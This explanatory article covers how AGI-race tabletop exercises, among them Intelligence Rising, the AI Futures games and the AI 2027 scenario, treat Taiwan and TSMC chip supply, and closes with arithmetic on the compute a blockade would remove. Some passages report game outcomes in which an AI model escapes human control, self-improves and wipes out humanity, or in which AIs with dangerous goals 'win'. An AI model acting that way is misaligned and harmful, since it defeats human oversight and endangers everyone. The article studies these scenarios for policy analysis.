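# Taiwan and Advanced Chip Supply in Exercises about AGI Crises

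## AI crisis exercises and Taiwan's place in chip production

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers and officials who worry about a race between the United States and China to build AGI have begun using tabletop exercises to rehearse the crises such a race might cause. In these games, people play governments, companies or other actors, choose moves in turns and discuss the results. Many of the games come to involve Taiwan, a self-governed island of about 23 million people off the coast of China, because of its chip industry. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the processors that train and run the most capable AI systems, and most of its factories are on the island.

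### How a tabletop exercise works

AI crisis exercises borrow their form from war games, which soldiers have played for about two centuries and analysts had extended to nuclear catastrophes by the 1960s. A well-documented example is Intelligence Rising, which *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes from its organisers' point of view. It began in 2018 as unstructured role play, and its designers gave it a fixed structure at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. Four or more teams try to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Some play states, typically the United States and China, and others play technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent. Between September 2020 and July 2024 the organisers ran 43 games over almost 200 hours, or roughly four and a half hours a game.

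These exercises usually run in turns, each representing months or years. The facilitator, who runs the exercise, starts each turn by describing the state of the world. The teams confer, bargain with one another (often in private) and announce what they will do. The facilitator then decides the results, and the next turn starts from there. Some facilitators rely on judgement alone, others use dice, tables or a computer model, and many combine judgement with these tools.

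The facilitator's rulings strongly affect how an exercise unfolds. Suppose the team playing China sends its coast guard to turn back cargo ships bound for Taiwan. The facilitator has to decide whether the ships obey, how soon the chip shortage affects American data centres and whether Chinese industry suffers too. A facilitator who believes that AI progress stalls without new chips will run a very different crisis from one who thinks the machines already installed are enough for a year.

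Such a game is mostly useful for learning which moves are available and why somebody might choose them. If a team picks a blockade, the organisers can ask what it hoped to gain, what it feared would happen if it waited, and which response caught it unprepared. Gruetzemacher and colleagues group such games with scenario planning, which helps people prepare for futures that are "plausible but not necessarily likely". They cite the oil company Shell, which used scenarios to come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors.

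If players went to war over Taiwan in 20 of 40 games, nobody could conclude that the real chance of war is one in two. The games share a rulebook, a starting situation and often the same few facilitators, so they are far from independent observations. The players are also only standing in for real leaders. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even American participants struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and an outsider who plays Xi Jinping, China's president, has to guess at far more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on a structured interview in which an outside expert asked the three senior facilitators what they had learned, and they provide no statistical record of the 43 games.

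### One chip, from design to data centre

A facilitator who has to rule on a blockade of Taiwan needs to know what the island contributes to chip production. Following one product, a Blackwell processor from the American company Nvidia, is the easiest way to see this.

Nvidia designs the processor itself and owns no factory to make it. This first step requires little physical input from Taiwan, but engineers tailor each design to a specific TSMC manufacturing process, so another manufacturer could not simply use the same files. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said "No TSMC, no Nvidia," according to Domino Theory, an outlet that covers Taiwan.

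The design then goes to a fab, or chip factory, where machines build circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Each wafer yields dozens of large processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Manufacturers label their processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations, but the numbers no longer match the size of any particular feature on the chip. Blackwell uses a 4 nm process. TSMC runs that process in Taiwan and, since late 2024, in Arizona, so this step depends heavily but not entirely on Taiwan.

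An AI processor die needs a large amount of very fast memory right beside it. According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade outlet, each Blackwell chip combines two large dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one working chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts the pieces side by side on a layer of dense wiring. In late 2025, all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan.

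The industry has also had the least spare capacity in packaging. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, found that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones, laptops and other products used much of the rest. In a shortage, chipmakers could switch some of that fab capacity to AI, but they had almost no spare packaging capacity, which makes Taiwan's packaging a tighter constraint on AI chip supply than its fabs.

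The last steps are easier to do outside Taiwan. Companies build the finished chips into servers, and two Taiwanese firms, Foxconn and Wistron, have set up server assembly in Houston and Dallas. The servers then go to data centres, most often in the United States. The Taipei Times (2026), citing an annual report about AI, reported that the country had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other.

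### How much of the supply is Taiwanese

Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips for AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). The annual report that the Taipei Times covered described the share of cutting-edge AI chips as nearly total. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, cites a November 2025 report that Nvidia buys all its top processors from TSMC.

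Other, smaller percentages measure shares of contract chipmakers' revenue, which covers old and cheap chips as well as the newest. The Taipei research firm TrendForce credited TSMC with a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts the whole island above 78%. He is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and is arguing a case, but the figure is about what one would expect from TSMC plus smaller Taiwanese chipmakers. Neither figure is much use for an AI crisis, because neither isolates the newest processors, which are the ones that matter there.

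The 90% figures need some care because TSMC's share, which used to be practically the same as Taiwan's, now includes output from its fab in Arizona.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. The City of Phoenix says the fab's yields, the proportion of chips that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan. Apple says it will get more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), though many of those will be small parts for phones and watches. NVIDIA says the plant is making Blackwell wafers "in volume" but doesn't give a number.

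Wafers made in Arizona still cross the Pacific for packaging. In July 2026 TSMC finished some of the first Arizona-made GB300 processors, a later Blackwell model. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report that they had to go back to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging before they could be used in servers. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, likewise counted Blackwell packaging among the steps that remained offshore that month. In a crisis, an Arizona die that cannot reach a packaging line adds no computing power.

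Two projects are meant to change this. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona that I-Connect007 expected to open in 2027 or 2028. Amkor and TSMC have since signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging there, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026). TSMC also began early work on its own packaging plant in 2026. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Reuters that the company aims to have CoWoS in Arizona before 2029, as quoted in Orion's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*.

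The table shows the state of the main Phoenix plants in early December 2026. The equipment dates come from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, and most of the other details come from GeekRadar.

| Plant | Process | Stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025; equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 (target) |
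| Third fab | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade (target) |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No public date |
| Packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | Before 2029 (target) |

Work on a fourth fab has also started. The second fab is a useful guide to how long a new fab takes to begin volume production. Builders completed its structure in 2025, and it will take about two more years to ship chips in quantity, because TSMC has to install the tools and get the line to produce good chips consistently, and each customer then has to qualify its designs on it. Focus Taiwan reported that in January 2026 TSMC moved this fab's start date from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner.

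TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona for 12 fabs and packaging plants, by the count in the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). About 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond should be in Arizona once the announced fabs are complete, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, counted 16 fabs and packaging plants under construction or planned. He said the United States could never match that number however much it built (TechNews, *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*, 2026). TSMC keeps research and pilot production for new processes in Taiwan, as Haver Analytics points out, so Arizona depends on the island for its next generation of technology as well as for packaging.

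In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (August 2025), Powers-Riggs and Bresnick judged that the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. The earlier date for the second fab improves that outlook slightly, but progress on packaging matters more. The packaging plant is in early construction with a target of "before 2029", which gives little reason to change their estimate much.

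### What the other chipmakers can do

Two companies besides TSMC make leading-edge chips: Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Taiwan was briefly behind both on the newest generation. Samsung and Intel had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

Samsung's Exynos 2600 is a phone processor and Intel's Panther Lake is for laptops, so they are weak evidence that either firm could supply AI chips. AI dies are far bigger, and a stray defect is more likely to ruin a bigger die, so a firm can do well with phone chips and still struggle to make AI processors economically. Volume is also a problem. Samsung's contract chipmaking brought in $12.63 billion in 2025 against TSMC's $122.54 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70%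 of global foundry market* (2026). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick called TSMC the only company producing at the scale and precision that frontier AI needs, though Samsung and Intel have since narrowed the gap in precision. Moving a Blackwell-class design to either firm would still mean redesigning and requalifying it, which takes far longer than the weeks or months a crisis might last.

China's own manufacturers are further behind. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes them. Export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and without these machines SMIC cannot get consistently high yields below 7 nm. Domino Theory puts Huawei's output at roughly 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and projects that Huawei will not match Nvidia's H200, a processor from the generation before Blackwell, until late 2027 at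 the earliest. By comparison, several American data centre projects are each expected to hold a million AI chips or more. Chinese companies do obtain some foreign processors. In January 2026 Washington agreed to allow H200 sales to China, but it was unclear how many of the chips, which TSMC also makes, would arrive.

### Taiwan's political position

The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, although it has never governed the island. Its stated policy is "peaceful reunification", which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe as resting on threats and coercion short of full-scale war. The Communist Party has staked part of its legitimacy on eventually settling Taiwan's status, while public opinion in Taiwan has moved steadily away from unification. Beijing's interest in the island therefore long predates AI and would continue even if Taiwan lost all its fabs.

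The United States broke off formal relations with Taiwan in 1979, when it recognised the government in Beijing. American law still requires it to make defensive weapons available to Taiwan, but no treaty obliges it to fight, and presidents have mostly declined to say whether they would. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, is meant to discourage China from attacking and Taiwan from declaring independence, since neither can be sure what the United States would do. In an exercise, the team playing the United States therefore has to decide for itself whether to defend Taiwan.

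Xi has ordered China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. The order sets a standard of readiness and does not fix a date for an attack, as William Burns, then director of the CIA, said publicly in 2023. Whether the army will meet the standard is uncertain, given recent corruption scandals and its lack of combat experience.

The silicon shield is the claim that Taiwan's role in chip supply deters China from attacking and gives other countries a reason to defend the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick emphasize Beijing's fear of disrupting supply chains, while Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, emphasizes that Washington would have to protect the island because it could not do without its chips.

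## How often AI exercises turn to Taiwan, and under what rules

The best published record of how often AI exercises turn to Taiwan comes from the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who looked back over their 43 games. They remembered that Taiwan came up often but generally didn't decide how the game ended. But in about a third of their most recent games, China invaded the island and took over TSMC's fabs, mainly to gain compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems.

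### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The standard game has two government teams and two company teams. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team divides its research effort among the possible AI advances on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances make others possible. It also chooses two policy actions, which the players describe in their own words. These can be a treaty, a recruitment drive, a cyberattack, a blockade or nearly anything else. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices at once.

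Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe four numbers that track each team's resources: soft power, hard power, cyber power and a budget. Hard power represents military strength, which the facilitator uses to judge whether actions such as an invasion or a blockade succeed. Another score, AI research capacity, combines researchers, data and compute, and determines how fast a team can move along the technology tree. All teams share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10 and might fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

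A team can win by safely developing AGI or an equally powerful collection of AI services. It can also win by keeping one of its resource scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone deploys AGI or its equivalent without enough safety work.

Suppose the China team uses one of its two policy actions for the turn to blockade Taiwan. The facilitator compares China's hard power with that of the United States, perhaps rolls a die, and decides whether the blockade holds. If it does, the American companies lose some of their AI research capacity. The US team can respond in the next turn, and its response will probably make the world somewhat less stable.

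Compute became so contentious in these games that the designers eventually wrote a separate rule for it at a participant's request. Without such a rule, a chip shortage can appear only as a lower combined research score.

### The players and the facilitators' memories

The organisers mostly ran the game for groups that already existed and had arranged to play together.

| Who hosted the game | Games |
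|---|---|
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Others | 3 |

A typical game had 8 to 12 players, with two or three on each team. The conference games had 20 to 60 people, and all took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance. In another 15, more than half were training to join those fields. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. The only in-person game in Asia was in Singapore.

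Three people facilitated all of these games, sometimes together. Shahar Avin ran 20, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. All three had helped design the game, and they regularly shared lessons with one another, so their recollections are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking 11 themes, including military actions or threats, by how prominent they had been. Facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who was not a facilitator, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games to refresh their memories. Each then listed answers to three broad questions, and in a session led by Saeri they grouped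 the answers and agreed on a label for each group.

This is a sensible way to find out what experienced facilitators think they have learned, but a weak way to measure how often something happened. People remember a dramatic invasion better than a turn in which China left Taiwan alone, and most of the games had no form to check those memories against. A tally of the rankings in the 17 forms would have come closer to a real count, but the findings on Taiwan come from the facilitators' lists and discussion.

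### How Taiwan can come up often and decide little

One of the groups that emerged from the session is labeled "Taiwan often comes up but is not determinative". The facilitators recalled that military force usually played no major role until late in a game. When it did, the cause was usually Taiwan or a naval blockade of China, and the result was important but not a "game changer".

Another group concerns disruptions to chip supply, which tended to slow AI progress without stopping it and to create instability and mistrust. In the facilitators' example, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, and research at American companies slows. The United States responds and global stability falls, but the two sides contain the crisis.

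In a separate discussion of compute, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan in around a third of the most recent games, and that this led the Chinese military to invade and take control of TSMC's fabs. American and other Western AI companies then fell back significantly because they could get new chips only from fabs outside Taiwan. In some games, China also gained compute by restarting the captured fabs.

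Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not define "most recent". A third would be four invasions if they meant the last 12 games, and eight if they meant the last 24. The figure also leaves out games in which China moved against Taiwan mainly for political reasons, and games in which players argued about the island but did nothing. The share of games with a Taiwan crisis of some kind therefore can't be worked out from this figure, and it could be well above a third.

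The two findings are compatible because one is about how often China seized the fabs and the other is about how much Taiwan affected the ending. In Intelligence Rising, a lot usually happens after any fight over chips. More than one team often reaches AGI on the final turn, and each then rolls separately to see whether its system is safe. A single unsafe system is enough to ruin the ending. Cyber theft late in the game can also suddenly wipe out a lead. China might seize the fabs in the third turn and set the American companies back, and the game could still end badly because two teams rushed to deploy and one rolled an unsafe system.

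Teams can also catch up through cyber power, which was often decisive late in the game, frequently because a team used it to steal research from a rival that was ahead. The runner-up is the side that is behind and expects the other to reach AGI first. Theft can help it within the same turn, while captured fabs can only supply chips later, if they work at all. Military action remained an option, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) highlighted the developers' growing concern that governments in the runner-up's position will use it.

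The scoring probably contributes to the finding that supply disruptions slow AI without stopping it. An American company that can't get new chips still has its researchers, data and installed machines. When one number stands for all of these, a facilitator will naturally deduct only some of the points. The finding may well be realistic, but the facilitators' memories are poor evidence for it because the rule makes any other result unlikely.

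They also had to assume when TSMC's Arizona fabs would start production. Their games used 2026 or 2027, and while writing up the study they worried that this was too optimistic because the latest news pointed to 2028. The assumption turned out to be slightly pessimistic for processor dies, but those dies have still needed packaging in Taiwan. A facilitator who treats the Arizona fab as a full substitute for Taiwan, even on a small scale, will make the loss of Taiwan look milder than it would be today.

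### The Paris game

TIME's 2025 article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris and set in 2026. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers took part. About an hour in, the US team decided to hold back Chinese AI by blocking all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher, the facilitator, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

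So the danger to Taiwan came from the facilitator's ruling on an American move, before the China team had done anything to the island. The ruling was plausible, because if China can no longer buy chips made in Taiwan, it has less to lose when production there stops and perhaps more to gain by controlling the fabs. But another facilitator could reasonably have ruled that a ban changed little, since China had already lived under American chip controls for several years without attacking. A third might have given China a less drastic way to retaliate, such as cutting off minerals that American industry needs. Either of those rulings would have given the players a different crisis that did not involve Taiwan.

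American policy in the real 2026 moved at least partly in the other direction when Washington agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, so the Paris players explored a course that the US government has so far avoided. This doesn't show that the ruling was wrong, because nobody has tested a complete ban.

The invasion remained secondary in the game. By 2027, a series of breakthroughs had brought human-level AI within reach, and no team had spent anything on safety research that turn. One team then deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity. Taiwan had come up within the first hour but had little to do with the ending, which fits what the facilitators remembered from their earlier games.

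TIME notes that the organisers expect extremely powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years, and built this view into the rules. Gruetzemacher said he hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things can go wrong. Given that purpose, the organisers have good reason to end the game in an AI catastrophe. A long war over chip factories would teach players a different lesson and take up time the facilitator needs for the AI part of the story.

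### The AI Futures exercises

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, runs another well-known series of exercises. Players have narrower roles than in Intelligence Rising, and events move much faster. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an afternoon session with about a dozen people, guided by a facilitator from the project. One player was the US president, another was the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everybody working on AI safety. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months. Other sessions have lasted more than six hours.

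One player has written about two versions that differ mainly in which government is cautious. In "Plan A", the American executive branch is more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It leads an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", China's government is the worried and competent one. It finds both the risk of human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. Everyone else, including the AI companies and Europe, behaves as the players think they would in reality.

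Humans won "Plan A" easily because they managed to pause, while the AIs easily won "Optimal China". The player who described both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, its alternative is to carry on and probably win the race, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. China has no comparable threat because the United States has far more compute and more influence abroad. In "Plan A", the China team made a counterproposal to the American deal, but trading partners like Brazil would not support the counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", even if the China team put all of its resources into closing the compute gap, it would still have nothing to offer an American government that did not fear losing control of AI.

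Taiwan became much more important partway through this game, after conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and, with them, much of the world's installed AI chips. Taiwan was the largest source of new chips, so each month of its production then made up a larger share of the world's total compute.

The strikes made Taiwan more important even though nobody had acted against Taiwan itself. The player suggested that a technical change could do the same peacefully. If a far more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip, the installed machines would lose much of their value and the fabs able to make the new chip would become extremely important. In both cases the crisis reaches Taiwan because the existing stock has become less useful, whereas in the usual story China moves first because it is short of chips.

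Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought the China team could have played more aggressively. The obvious target for a bolder team would have been the American advantage in compute, and blockading or invading Taiwan is one of the few ways to slow the future growth of that advantage. But the scenario starts only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which leaves China very little time to benefit. A reader of the player's account objected that the exercise doesn't account enough for the loss of Taiwan, which the reader thought was fairly likely and would matter unless AI progress were extremely steep.

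This account is one player's recollection of one game, shared under rules that allow people to say what happened but not who was there. It is useful for showing how a game can turn to Taiwan, but it can't show whether other AI Futures games have done so in the same way or at all.

### Taiwan in AI 2027

The same group's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario written as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write it.

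By the middle of 2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, made up of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older foreign chips and domestic chips that are about three years behind the best. Its leading company is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leader decides to centralise the country's AI research under state control and build an enormous data centre next to a nuclear power plant. Some members of the Communist Party discuss going further and blockading or fully invading Taiwan.

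China's leaders choose espionage first, and in February 2027 their spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage. Both governments then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. These deployments remain signals through the spring of 2027, while the AI race continues.

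Much as in Intelligence Rising, stealing a model here gives the runner-up a quick way to catch up. But DeepCent then has to scramble to run the stolen model efficiently on the compute it has. China still has the chip shortage that gave some Party members a reason to think about Taiwan.

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an alternative to AI 2027, starts from almost the same chip shortage but ends up with a war. China again depends on old and smuggled chips and can't keep up with OpenBrain, and it invades Taiwan in late 2026. The war destroys TSMC's fabs and limits the growth of compute for years. China has not invaded in the real late 2026, but the two scenarios still show that authors can start with a China short of compute in 2026 and disagree completely about what it does next. The shortage alone doesn't determine whether Beijing would accept the risks of a war.

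A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked Kokotajlo's team to either publish the rules of its exercise or revise its compute forecast to allow for the United States losing its chip supply from Taiwan. The commenter worried that China might then end up with about as much compute as the United States. In AI 2027, a company that is comfortably ahead can slow down if it finds that its AI has dangerous goals. If the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. This argument holds only if the loss of new chips would erase a large American lead in installed chips before AGI arrives. Publishing the rules would at least show what the exercises assume about the chip numbers and the timing.

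### Design choices that change the result

The length of a turn may matter more than any other rule. A blockade takes time to hurt AI companies because they can keep using the chips they already have. In Intelligence Rising, a turn lasts two years, long enough for a shortage to have serious effects and perhaps for China to restart a captured fab. An AI Futures game that begins nine months before superintelligence might end before either happens. A sensible China team would therefore be more interested in Taiwan in Intelligence Rising, even with the same goals and information.

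Intelligence Rising also makes it easy to start a war. Each team gets two policy actions a turn, and invading Taiwan uses one, the same as a scholarship programme would. In reality an invasion would occupy a government completely and require months of visible preparation. But the stability score gives players who watch it a reason to hold back late in the game, because if it has already fallen to 2 or 3, a war over Taiwan might take it to zero and make everyone lose.

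Nobody plays Taiwan in the standard version of Intelligence Rising. The designers tried additional teams in the early, unstructured games and found that actors with no advanced AI research and no authority over it had few options and hardly affected the outcome. They concluded that a few powerful teams could produce plausible stories, though they thought a larger war game with many more actors would be worthwhile.

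This reasoning is fair for most countries but less convincing for Taiwan. TSMC doesn't develop frontier AI, but every leading AI company depends on the chips it makes. A Taiwanese team could ration chips to win promises of protection, send engineers abroad, threaten to disable its own fabs or make a private deal with Beijing. Without a Taiwanese team, the facilitator has to decide whether Taiwan does any of this, usually in a few minutes while resolving several other actions. Taiwan can easily become a prize that other teams win or lose. The roles that players describe in the AI Futures games don't include Taiwan either.

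The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that they ruled slightly differently on the same kind of action, such as a government nationalising a company. Rulings on Taiwan leave at least as much room for differences, since they involve military operations, shipping and chip production at once. The three facilitators have backgrounds in philosophy of science, computer science and information systems. They may know Taiwan well, but a specialist in naval warfare or the Chinese military would probably rule differently on whether an invasion succeeds and what condition it leaves the fabs in.

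The players bring assumptions too. People who work on AI governance know that compute limits AI progress and that most of the best chips come from Taiwan, so when they play China, they will quickly think of moving on Taiwan to gain compute. Specialists in Chinese politics might think first about the Communist Party's legitimacy or an election in Taipei. The finding that compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan is therefore mainly evidence about how people in AI circles reason when they play China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were more comfortable playing Western actors, and they doubted that a confident portrayal was necessarily accurate.

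Players' interests also changed over the years. Early in the project the designers thought of talented researchers as the scarce resource in AI, but in the later games it was compute. By 2024 Nvidia had become the world's most valuable listed company, and think tanks were publishing proposals to govern AI by controlling chips. Players who had read this news had more reason to fight over Taiwan, and the new compute rule then drew more attention to chips. The increase in seizures of TSMC's fabs could reflect a better understanding of AI, a fashion among the players or a change in the rules, and the facilitators' recollections aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

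Games with the same name can have different rules. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre where Avin works, lists five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play game and an educational board game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded all games that used a "policy tree", a set of ready-made AI policies that the designers introduced in 2023. Players who are given a list of policies could easily be less inclined to invent a blockade, so the one-in-three figure may not apply to newer versions.

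Some exercises fix the crisis in advance, so they can't show how often players would arrive at Taiwan by themselves. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, presents players with an acute national security crisis and asks how the US government should respond. Another *Infinite Potential* paper (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of one such scenario, about a robot insurgency. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a 2025 exercise in Warsaw for 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement. Moves by the great powers repeatedly overrode the players' campaigns, and fear of war made governments more anxious about public protest. The organisers had set out to test those campaigns under geopolitical stress, so the prominence of great-power conflict was largely their choice.

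The American government has held its own exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process for AGI in 2022. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce and from the intelligence community met in the White House Situation Room and played out likely American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended. These officials knew far more about Taiwan's defences and American war plans than the students and AI researchers in most of the public games, so they could have reached quite different conclusions about the island.

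## How much computing power a loss of Taiwan would remove

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would stop most of the supply of new AI chips but leave the chips already in data centres running. How much this would hurt AI developers depends on how many more chips they need before one of them builds an AI system that settles the race.

### Why the side that is behind might cut supply

A competitor that is behind in AI and can't speed up its own progress can still try to slow the leader. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026) applies this reasoning to China, arguing that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to disable TSMC, which missiles could do without an invasion.

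Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that China's opportunity may be shrinking. As TSMC's foreign plants meet more of American demand, cutting off Taiwan will do less damage, so a government already considering the move has a reason to act early. But they aren't sure Chinese leaders think this way. It is debatable whether Xi believes AGI is close, and China seems to be putting more effort into using AI in fields such as robotics.

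Cutting Taiwan's chip supply would achieve little if the leader could finish developing AGI with the chips it already had. It would also make little sense if the runner-up relied on Taiwan as heavily as the leader did. Fairly simple arithmetic can test both conditions.

### The stock-and-flow formula

Let S be the installed compute, F the compute added each month, t the share of those additions made in Taiwan, and T the number of months until the decisive system. Without a crisis, developers would have S + FT by then, of which Taiwan would have supplied tFT. So the share of compute they would lose is:

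Share lost = tFT / (S + FT)

Purely for illustration, suppose developers start with S = 100 units of compute, would normally add F = 6 units a month, and rely on Taiwan for a share t = 0.9 of those additions. After nine months, they would have had 154 units, including 48.6 new units from Taiwan, so the loss is about 32%. After 24 months, they would have had 244 units, including 129.6 new units from Taiwan, so the loss is about 53%. The percentage lost keeps rising with time but can never exceed t, which is 90% here.

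A smaller stock makes the percentage loss bigger. If half the stock is destroyed first, as happened in the "Optimal China" game, the nine-month loss rises from 32% to about 47%. A new kind of AI that needed new hardware would have the same effect. If only 10 of the original 100 units were still useful, developers would lose about 76% of their useful compute.

### Growing additions and chips in transit

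The formula assumes that F stays constant, but AI companies have been adding more compute every year. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI processor in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by comparing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second with the H100's. Real performance can differ from these specifications, and most of the sales estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two.

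Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That is 1.5 million a month, or 7.5% of the 20 million, so the illustrative value of 6% was a little low.

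Assuming constant additions is the bigger problem. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the total to around 60 million by the end of that year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports slightly faster growth since 2022, at 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1).

If the stock multiplies at a steady rate, its starting size no longer matters and the formula becomes simpler:

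Share lost = t × (1 − 1/G)

G is the factor by which the stock would have grown by the deadline. If the stock triples each year, G is about 2.3 after nine months and 9 after 24 months. With t still at 0.9, the losses are 51% and 80%, much larger than with constant additions.

Chips in transit reduce the loss. A chip that has left Taiwan might spend weeks or months in shipping, server assembly and installation before it does any work. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if this delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. After a blockade starts, data centres could keep growing as planned until the chips in transit run out, so G should cover only the months after that.

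The table uses t = 0.9 throughout. The first column of results repeats the illustrative example, and the others assume that the stock would have tripled every year.

| Months until the decisive system | Constant additions | Tripling yearly, no chips in transit | Tripling yearly, three months in transit | Tripling yearly, six months in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 24% | 38% | 22% | 0% |
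| 9 | 32% | 51% | 38% | 22% |
| 12 | 38% | 60% | 51% | 38% |
| 24 | 53% | 80% | 77% | 73% |

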